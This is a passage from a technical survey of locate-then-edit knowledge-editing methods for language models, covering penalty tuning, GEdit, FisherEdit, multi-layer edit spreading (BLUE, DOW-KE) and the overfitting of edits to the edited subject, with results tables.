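With the smallest sample, the edited model performs at chance. As the sample grows beyond that, efficacy and generalisation fall, as they would if lp were increasing.

Small samples tend to understate the least used directions, which can explain this. For independent Gaussian keys, a sample with m times as many keys as each key has entries inflates the inverse of C by about m / (m - 1) on average. At m = 2, this doubles a typical key's editability (how easily it can be edited under the penalties), which has the same effect as halving lp. In GPT-2 XL, the average attained fraction would rise from 30% to 46%. The inflation is only 11% at m = 10, but it grows without bound as m approaches 1.

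A researcher who shrinks the sample should therefore retune lp or add a norm penalty. More caution is needed with Llama 2 7B than with GPT-2 XL. Llama 2 7B's overall score for single edits was 79.0 with the full sample, 65.0 with a sample twice the key's length, and 83.8 with a sample ten times the key's length. Gupta and colleagues did not test small samples on sequential edits or measure their effect on general abilities.

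### A pilot sweep

A single score can hide which penalty is too weak. In the worked example, raising either strength from 1 to 10 leaves a similar error but has quite different side effects:

| lp | ln | Share of squared error left | Squared norm of D | Output drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 39% | 0.406 | 0.531 |
| 1 | 10 | 76% | 0.034 | 0.102 |
| 10 | 1 | 82% | 0.028 | 0.031 |

A pilot sweep can track these three quantities separately:

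1. Compute the keys and target values for a few hundred edits, and collect a second set of preserved keys from text that did not go into C, such as code or conversation.
2. Vary the ratio ln / lp in factors of ten. At each ratio, vary the common scale in factors of about three.
3. Record the edit error as a share of ||R||^2, the weight drift as ||W - W0|| / ||W0||, and the output drift on the second set of keys as a share of the layer's original squared output.
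4. Run the full behavioural tests, including free generation, on the few settings that look best.

The first three steps take little compute because the slow search for target values happens only once. The penalty matrix also has the same eigenvectors as C at every setting, so one eigendecomposition is enough for the whole sweep.

If the real edits will arrive in sequence, the behavioural tests should use the planned batch size and number of updates, because a setting that looks safe after one batch can still let the weights drift over a hundred batches. The targets for sequential edits usually depend on the already edited model, so they must be searched for separately under each setting.

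### GEdit: a strength for each edit

A pilot sweep gives one pair of strengths for all edits, but keys differ in how easy they are to edit. Liu and colleagues address this in GEdit by fixing the editability in advance and solving for the strength. For MEMIT with a single edit, the rule is

lp = k^T C^-1 k / c

where c is the desired editability. Every edit then attains the same fraction, c / (1 + c), of its residual. This is 67% at c = 2, which they give as an example. GEdit uses the same rule with the most heavily used directions removed.

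The rule relaxes the penalty for hard edits and tightens it for easy ones. Suppose that three edits have residuals of the same length, and compare a fixed lp of 15,000 with the adaptive rule at c = 1:

| k^T C^-1 k | Fixed lp: attained | Fixed lp: drift | Adaptive lp | Adaptive: attained | Adaptive: drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (hard) | 25% | 0.75 | 5,000 | 50% | 3 |
| 15,000 | 50% | 1 | 15,000 | 50% | 1 |
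| 45,000 (easy) | 75% | 0.75 | 45,000 | 50% | 0.33 |

(Drift is relative to the middle edit.)

The hard edit now succeeds as well as the others, but it disturbs ordinary outputs four times as much as before, and total drift rises by 73%. A fixed strength of about 8,200 would cause the same total drift and leave 29% less total squared error. This is because, for separate edits, a fixed strength minimises total squared error plus lp times total drift, so no other set of strengths can achieve a lower error at the same drift.

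The adaptive rule makes sense if an edit must attain some minimum share of its residual before the answer changes. At a fixed strength of 8,200, the hard edit attains only 38%. If all three edits need half, the fixed strength fails on that edit, while the adaptive rule succeeds on all three. But the rule equalises only the fraction attained, and some facts may need a larger fraction than others, so some edits may still fail.

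For a single edit, the rule is also simpler than it looks. Changing a common scale doesn't change the edit's direction, so the result is

D = c / (1 + c) × r k^T M^-1 / (k^T M^-1 k)

This is the exact edit multiplied by a constant, so the adaptive strength does not change the spill-over per unit of edit. Any improvement in that ratio must come from GEdit's different penalty matrix.

An editor can also choose keys that are easier to edit instead of weakening the penalty. *ManiEdit* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for long passages, which offer a choice of tokens to supply the keys. It splits each passage at tokens with a high k^T C^-1 k, because a fixed output change at such a key causes less drift.

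In a sequence of edits, GEdit adds the products of past keys to the penalty matrix and scales the whole matrix by the adaptive strength. The matrix grows as past keys accumulate, so the strength must fall to keep new edits equally complete. A hard edit late in the sequence therefore weakens the protection of both earlier edits and ordinary text. The update also no longer matches the batch solution, which gives every past key a weight of one.

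### GEdit's results and ablations

Liu and colleagues first tested fixed penalty strengths from 5,000 to 50,000 over 10,000 CounterFact edits. They counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the model's top answer. With GEdit's penalty matrix on Llama 3 8B, efficacy peaked at 76.3% at a strength of 15,000 and fell to 38.6% at 50,000. On GPT-J, the best strength was around 20,000, with 87.4% efficacy. HSE, the version of MEMIT for long sequences, failed completely on Llama 3 8B at every strength up to 20,000 and worked only at 50,000.

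They then added each part of GEdit separately to three existing methods. The first part replaces C with a simpler model of the keys or, for AlphaEdit, widens the projector. The second is the adaptive strength with c = 1.25. Efficacy on GPT-J after 10,000 single edits was:

| Method | Standard version | New model of the keys | Adaptive strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMMET | 54.6% | 76.4% | 77.5% |
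| HSE | 26.7% | 71.7% | 78.1% |
| AlphaEdit | 83.7% | 85.4% | 84.1% |

On Llama 3 8B, the adaptive strength kept EMMET and HSE working for all 10,000 edits, whereas the new model of the keys only postponed their collapse. For AlphaEdit, by contrast, the adaptive strength only postponed the collapse from 2,000 edits to 5,000, while the wider projector prevented it.

The new model helped HSE a great deal even though it forbids no directions there. It keeps the most used directions of C and reduces the rest to a diagonal matrix. The diagonal entries of a symmetric matrix lie between its smallest and largest eigenvalues, so the reduction tends to raise the penalty on the least used directions. Part of the gain may therefore come from the same effect that a norm penalty has.

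With both parts, GEdit did best on two of three models after 5,000 single CounterFact edits:

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 88.7% | 52.9% | 4.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | GEdit | 85.4% | 50.1% | 4.9% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 95.7% | 51.9% | 7.1% |
| GPT-J | GEdit | 98.1% | 57.9% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | HSE | 87.1% | 65.4% | 14.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit | 0% | 0% | 0% |
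| Llama 3 8B | GEdit | 96.4% | 67.8% | 15.0% |

After 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, GEdit's generalisation was 64.7%, compared with 61.5% for the best fixed strength. The edited model's general knowledge score fell from 62% to 58%, and its sentiment classification score stayed above 92%. Locality fell more, from 14.3% before editing to 6.1% after 10,000 edits on GPT-J.

In the earlier test with a fresh copy of Llama 3 8B for each edit, GEdit succeeded 99.9% of the time. It lowered the probability of correct answers on neighbouring prompts by 1.0 percentage point, compared with 3.3 for MEMIT. The two methods differ in both penalty matrix and penalty strength, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the adaptive rule.

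The rule's guarantee covers only single edits. For batches, Liu and colleagues suggest averaging editability as a rough summary.

### FisherEdit: a strength for each weight

GEdit varies the penalty between edits and between input directions. Yang and colleagues vary it between individual entries of the matrix. Their method, FisherEdit, minimises

||D K1 - R||^2 + ||D Kp||^2 + ln × sum over i, j of F_ij D_ij^2

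where Kp holds the keys of earlier edits and F_ij estimates how strongly weight (i, j) affects the model's predictions. If every F_ij is 1, the last term is the ordinary norm penalty.

The justification comes from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the edited model's predictions match the original's and positive otherwise, so it has a minimum at D = 0 and its first derivatives vanish there. For a small change, the leading term is therefore quadratic:

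KL ≈ (1/2) u^T F_full u

Here u contains all the entries of D, and F_full is the Fisher information matrix. This matrix is the average of g g^T, where g is the gradient of the log-probability of an answer drawn from the model's own predictions. It appears because the second derivative of the log-probability equals the second derivative of the probability divided by the probability, minus g g^T. The first term averages to zero over the model's predictions because probabilities always sum to 1, which leaves only the average of -g g^T.

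For one edited matrix in Llama 3 8B, F_full would have about 59 million rows and columns. Yang and colleagues keep only its diagonal, which gives one number per weight and ignores interactions between weights. They estimate the diagonal by squaring the gradients of the loss on 1,000 questions from MMLU, one question at a time. These gradients use the correct answers instead of answers sampled from the model, so the link to KL divergence is looser than in the derivation.

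By the chain rule, the gradient for W_ij at one token is the gradient for output i times key entry j. If these two factors are independent, F_ij is the mean squared output gradient times the mean squared key entry. The output penalty includes the mean squared key entries and the correlations between them, but weights all outputs equally. FisherEdit omits the correlations but accounts for the importance of each output.

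### Solving row by row

The penalty still treats each row of D separately, so every row has its own closed form:

d_i = r_i K1^T (K1 K1^T + Kp Kp^T + ln diag(f_i))^-1

where d_i, r_i and f_i are row i of D, R and F. Rows no longer share one matrix to invert, and they no longer attain the same fraction of the residual. In the worked example, the penalty matrix diag(10, 2) gives 37.5%. If a second output had a tenth of the importance, its matrix would be diag(1, 0.2) and it would attain 85.7%. The output then doesn't move straight towards its target, because FisherEdit makes more of the change where it expects the model to be less sensitive.

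Inverting a separate 14,336 × 14,336 matrix for each of 4,096 rows would be far too slow. The small form of the update reduces each inversion to a system with one row per stored key, counting both new and past edits. With d outputs, keys of length m and q stored keys, the update takes roughly d m q^2 + d q^3 operations. This count grows during the stream even if batches stay the same size, and is about 160 times as large when q is 10,000 as when q is 1,000.

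At the scale of the experiments, this added little time. A batch of 100 edits took 213 seconds, compared with 196 for AlphaEdit. Estimating F took 17.7 minutes, while AlphaEdit's preparation took 10.8 hours. Much of that difference might disappear if AlphaEdit used the small samples that work for MEMIT, though nobody has reported that comparison.

### FisherEdit's margin over AlphaEdit

Yang and colleagues report these average scores after 975 CounterFact edits:

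| Model | AlphaEdit, norm penalty of 1 | AlphaEdit, best tested norm penalty | FisherEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 87.7 | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.8 | 77.3 | 79.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 84.1 |

On Llama 3 8B, most of the 1.1-point margin disappears once AlphaEdit has a better norm penalty. The remaining 0.3 points is about one standard deviation between runs (0.28 over three random orders of the edits). The advantage on Qwen2.5 7B is more convincing and comes mostly from generalisation (71.1% compared with 65.8%).

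Replacing F with a matrix of ones lowered specificity on Llama 3 8B from 75.7% to 72.2% and hardly changed the other two scores. Replacing it with random values lowered all three scores. Resetting only the most important 1% of weights to the layer's median value removed about half of the specificity advantage. These results suggest that the estimated pattern matters, although each replacement may also have changed the average strength of the penalty.

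However, the specificity of 75.7% comes from one run in the dataset's original order. Over the three random orders, specificity averaged 73.9% for FisherEdit and 73.8% for AlphaEdit. FisherEdit's lead in those runs came from generalisation, where it scored 92.7% and AlphaEdit 90.2%. The gap between F and a matrix of ones may also depend on the order of the edits, which the ablation does not test.

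The estimate of F seems robust. Estimating it from samples of 50 to 2,000 questions gave average scores between 87.9 and 88.7. After 1,000 edits, the ranking of weights by importance still had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.90 with the original ranking. Updating F after every batch slightly lowered the average score.

FisherEdit's largest gain over AlphaEdit was on RippleEdits, a dataset that tests related facts about the edited subject. On Olmo 3 7B, it raised the average score from 68.4 to 71.4 and specificity from 33.4% to 42.3%. These streams all had about 1,000 edits, a tenth as many as in the comparisons of GEdit, ENCORE and RLSEdit with AlphaEdit.

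## What the single-layer solution leaves out

Every penalty discussed so far is part of a least-squares problem for one matrix. For each edit, MEMIT and most later methods change several layers and solve one such problem per layer. The model's answer also depends on everything the network computes after those layers.

### Spreading an edit over several layers

MEMIT edits a run of layers, such as layers 4 to 8 in Llama 3 8B. Its target is the residual stream after the last of these layers, rather than the output of one feed-forward block. Gradient descent finds a vector z that would lead the model to the new answer if it replaced the current state h at the subject's last token. Every feed-forward block adds to the stream, so each edited block can supply part of the difference z - h. Meng and colleagues spread the change across layers because earlier work had found edits to be more robust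 when parameter changes are small.

The method goes through the layers from first to last. With n layers left to edit, including the current one, it takes three steps:

1. Run the model with all changes so far, and record this layer's keys and the state h after the last edited layer.
2. Set this layer's residual to (z - h) / n.
3. Solve the least-squares problem for this layer and add the weight change.

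Changing one layer alters the inputs to all later ones, so the keys need recomputing. Recomputing h passes any shortfall on to the later layers, which therefore receive larger shares.

In an idealised case, each layer attains half of its share, and its contribution reaches the last layer unaltered. As percentages of the original difference, five layers then give:

| Layers left | Assigned share | Delivered | Still missing |
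|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 90.0 |
| 4 | 22.5 | 11.3 | 78.8 |
| 3 | 26.3 | 13.1 | 65.6 |
| 2 | 32.8 | 16.4 | 49.2 |
| 1 | 49.2 | 24.6 | 24.6 |

The five layers deliver about 75% of the target, compared with 50% for one layer. Further layers add little because the missing fraction shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of layers. Reaching 90% would take 32 layers, which is every layer in Llama 3 8B.

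Spreading the edit across layers also keeps the weight changes small. If the layers have similar keys and penalties, the total squared norm of the five changes is less than a quarter of what a single layer would need to achieve the same 75%.

### Losses on the way through the network

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DOW-KE*, used AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B to measure how far real edits depart from the idealised case. Each layer achieved about half of its share, as expected from the penalties. But about 33% of the difference remained after the last layer, compared with the idealised 25%.

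The extra loss occurs because attention and the later feed-forward blocks respond to each contribution and change its direction. Chen and colleagues tracked the cosine between the direction added at a layer and the direction that arrives after layer 8, and compared it with a curve that is multiplied by 0.73 at each layer. If the useful part of each contribution shrinks at that rate and the perpendicular part has no effect, the idealised calculation leaves 34% missing, close to the measured value. Under these assumptions, layer 4 supplies 4% of what arrives and layer 8 supplies more than half.

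Editing more layers reduced the missing part but never eliminated it. Chen and colleagues also tried multiplying all the weight changes by a common factor. Larger factors improved efficacy and generalisation but lowered specificity. The overall score peaked at 0.9, so the best edit was slightly smaller than AlphaEdit's, which already falls a third short. An incomplete edit is not necessarily a fault, since the usual target search pushes the new answer's probability close to 100% unless it stops early.

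### When extra layers help

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta et al.) separates MEMIT's least-squares objective from its rule for spreading edits across layers, and compares editing one layer with editing several at different batch sizes. One layer was enough for single edits and for batches up to a limit that varied by model, such as 1,024 edits in GPT-2 XL. For larger batches, spreading the edits improved results on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J but not on Llama 2 7B.

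Editing more than one layer probably helps partly because a single layer can produce only a limited number of independent combinations of edits. The next layer has different keys, so it can produce some of the combinations that the first could not.

### The case against equal shares

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, argue that dividing one residual among the layers makes edits inaccurate. For 200 CounterFact edits, they added one layer's share of the residual directly to that layer's feed-forward output, without changing any weights. This raised the new answer's probability by almost 100 percentage points at the last edited layer, but by less than 70 at the other layers and less than 10 at the first. When they instead searched for a separate residual for each layer, the probability rose by nearly 100 points at every layer.

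This comparison exaggerates the problem, because the first of five layers receives a fifth of the residual and isn't meant to produce the answer alone, whereas the separately found residual is a complete edit. Li and colleagues also updated single layers with each kind of residual. Efficacy was on average more than three times as high with the separately found residuals, but that test has the same imbalance.

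Their theoretical argument is also weaker than it looks. They bound the difference between the weight change MEMIT makes at layer l and the change that would make the whole edit there. They first derive a bound with the factor (L - l) / (L - l + 1), where L is the last edited layer. This factor is always below 1, but they then replace it with the larger factor L - l, which keeps growing with distance. At the first of five layers, this raises the factor from 0.8 to 4. The bound's other distance-dependent term, the gap between the two layers' complete residuals, did grow with distance in their measurements.

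A further experiment is more persuasive. Li and colleagues edited the layers in order, ran a new target search for each, and stopped each search once the loss fell below 0.05. The average number of search steps was:

| Model | Steps at each successive layer |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 16.4, 8.4, 1.7, 0.3, 0.1 |
| GPT-J | 10.5, 1.7, 0.1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.0, 11.1, 0.6, 0, 0 |

After two layers were edited, almost no further change was needed. BLUE (Boundary Layer UpdatE) therefore edits only the first and last layers of the usual range and finds a separate target for each.

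After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, BLUE raised MEMIT's efficacy from 65.7% to 99.6% and its specificity from 51.6% to 83.8%. It raised AlphaEdit's specificity from 67.9% to 75.2%, but hardly changed AlphaEdit's scores on GPT-J. Li and colleagues report an average improvement of 35.6% over 12 combinations of model and method, but almost two thirds of that comes from two combinations in which the original method had nearly collapsed. The median improvement is about 13%. Li and colleagues took the baseline scores from the AlphaEdit paper instead of rerunning those methods.

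BLUE needs two target searches per edit, and these searches are the slowest part of editing. Chen and colleagues say this doubles the computation, while Li and colleagues report that BLUE saves time overall. The step counts suggest that the second search is often short. BLUE still uses the penalised least-squares solution at both layers, so neither layer fully reaches its target.

### Optimising the weight changes directly

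Chen and colleagues argue that better targets cannot solve this problem. They tested another method, FE, which finds a target at the first edited layer and uses a forward pass to derive matching targets for the others. The layers edited with FE also achieved only about half of what the targets required.

Their own method, DOW-KE, has no intermediate target. It starts from the fact that the closed-form update is a product of two matrices:

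D = R B, with B = K1^T (K1 K1^T + M)^-1

The matrix B determines which keys the change responds to, and R determines what it adds to the output for those keys. DOW-KE keeps a version of B fixed at each layer and replaces R with a free matrix. It then optimises the free matrices of all edited layers together by gradient descent through the whole model, using the same loss as the usual target search. Any weakening of the edit between layers now affects the gradient, so the optimisation can compensate for it.

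To protect other knowledge, DOW-KE removes heavily used input directions from B, much as GEdit does, and also keeps the change out of heavily used output directions. These results are for 2,000 edits in batches of 100:

| Model | Method | CounterFact, overall | CounterFact, specificity | zsRE, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit | 84.6 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit with BLUE | 89.3 | 75.2 | 57.0 |
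| Llama 3 8B | DOW-KE | 90.8 | 78.9 | 60.3 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 89.2 | 75.5 | 53.8 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit with BLUE | 89.3 | 75.2 | 54.2 |
| GPT-J | DOW-KE | 90.9 | 78.0 | 61.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 83.9 | 66.4 | 49.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit with BLUE | 89.5 | 76.6 | 50.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | DOW-KE | 87.7 | 71.9 | 54.4 |

Joint optimisation accounts for only part of the advantage. When Chen and colleagues gave AlphaEdit the same rule for excluding input directions, its specificity on Llama 3 8B was 77.6%, about ten points above the published figure, and its generalisation was 90.1%. Direct optimisation reached 95.6% generalisation at nearly the same specificity. Joint optimisation therefore seems to add about five points of generalisation, while the wider exclusion accounts for much of the specificity.

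On zsRE, DOW-KE's specificity on GPT-J was 34.6%, compared with 27.4% for the unedited model. The edits therefore changed the model's behaviour on unrelated questions, possibly by teaching it the dataset's answer format.

DOW-KE has no closed-form solution and no guarantee of a single best solution. The penalties also no longer control the size of the edit. For one edit, B is a single row, and strengthening the penalties shortens it, but the optimiser can undo this by enlarging the free matrix. The penalties then affect only the direction of B. Choosing which directions to exclude still involves a trade-off between specificity and generalisation. Widening the exclusion from 40% to 70% of the total use raised specificity from 71.6% to 84.6% but lowered generalisation from 97.5% to 94.7%.

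### Why sequential and batch solutions diverge

Dependence between layers is also why sequential and batch editing are equivalent only when each layer has its own objective. The batch-equivalent recursion stores a running sum of k k^T for each layer and relies on the keys in that sum staying valid. They stay valid at the first edited layer, because nothing before it changes, but not at later layers, where edits to earlier layers change the keys.

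Suppose a fact has the key (1, 0) in layer 5 when it is edited, and later edits to layer 4 shift this key to (1, 0.2). The stored sum still uses (1, 0), so it doesn't penalise changes to the second column of layer 5's matrix, even though they now disturb the fact. A batch editor finishes layer 4 before it computes any keys for layer 5, so its sum uses (1, 0.2). The stored products of residuals and keys go out of date in the same way.

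In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu and colleagues tested the effect by applying their recursion to MEMIT's dependent layers. They made 10,000 edits to Qwen3 8B, finding the targets either with the original model or with the model as edited so far:

| Method | CounterFact success | CounterFact paraphrases | zsRE success | zsRE paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 92.1% | 50.1% | 91.3% | 85.9% |
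| Sequential, targets from original model | 89.7% | 48.2% | 88.8% | 83.7% |
| Sequential, targets from edited model | 93.8% | 48.1% | 98.3% | 89.9% |

Out-of-date sums lowered scores by about two points when the targets came from the original model. When the targets came from the edited model, the sequential method did better than the batch solution on three of the four measures. Each search for a target then starts from the model's current state and can correct for some of the effects of earlier edits. The batch solution minimises squared error layer by layer, so a method that departs from it can still produce more correct answers.

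### Layer error and the model's answer

The output penalty is the same for all errors of the same length, whatever their direction. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 higher than its nearest rival, and moving the layer's output one unit in some direction reduces this lead by 2. An error of length 1 in that direction changes the answer, but it adds no more to the squared error than an error of length 1 in a direction that has no effect on later layers. FisherEdit's weights address this only partly, because they are averages over many questions and don't account for interactions between weights.

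Averaging also hides how the errors are distributed. A total squared error of 1 could come from 10,000 errors of length 0.01, which would probably change no answers, or from a single error of length 1.

C is an average over sampled text, so rare inputs have little influence on it. A key's weight in the output penalty is lp times its frequency. At the usual lp of 15,000, a key must make up one in 15,000 tokens to count as much as one edit. The key for a name that appears once in a million tokens has a weight of 0.015. Changing its output by a full residual is therefore penalised 1.5% as much as leaving an edit undone, unless the change also affects more common keys. Sampling more text makes the estimate of this frequency more accurate but doesn't make the name more common.

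Some errors do not appear in the objective. Because the key comes from the subject, an edit about who founded Microsoft changes the layer's output for almost any question about Microsoft. This change lowers the objective's error term, because the new output is the target for the edited key.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, measured the consequences. After an edit that makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, for example, they asked when Microsoft was founded, who founded Amazon, and which university Microsoft's founder attended. "Steve Jobs" is wrong in every case. Their results for GPT-J were:

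| Question | Measure | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same subject, different relation | Average probability of the edit's answer | 0.6% | 54.2% | 33.5% |
| | Correct answer more probable than the edit's | 80.4% | 6.8% | 17.7% |
| Different subject, same relation | Average probability of the edit's answer | 0.3% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| | Correct answer more probable than the edit's | 84.3% | 79.6% | 82.1% |
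| Two-step question | Average probability of the edit's answer | 0.3% | 41.0% | 25.8% |
| | Correct answer more probable than the edit's | 94.2% | 34.9% | 50.5% |

CounterFact's specificity score uses questions about a different subject, and these show little damage. The edits seriously damage other facts about the edited subject, which the score does not cover. Efficacy in the same experiments was at least 99.9%.

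A stronger norm penalty would reduce this damage only by weakening the edit, because the edit acts at the subject's last token, before the model has read the rest of the question. Zhang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they limited how much any single weight could change during fine-tuning. Looser limits made edits more successful but also made the edit's answer appear more often where it did not belong. Larger MEMIT batches hardly helped.

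They had more success with the target search. Their method, Learn the Inference, looks for a target that makes the edited model behave like the original model with the new fact written in its prompt. With ROME on GPT-J, this cut the average probability of the edit's answer on other questions about the subject from 54.2% to 10.2%. Efficacy stayed at 100%, while success on paraphrases fell from 99.3% to 96.3%. But the correct answer was more probable than the edit's on only 28.4% of these other questions, compared with 80.4% before editing.
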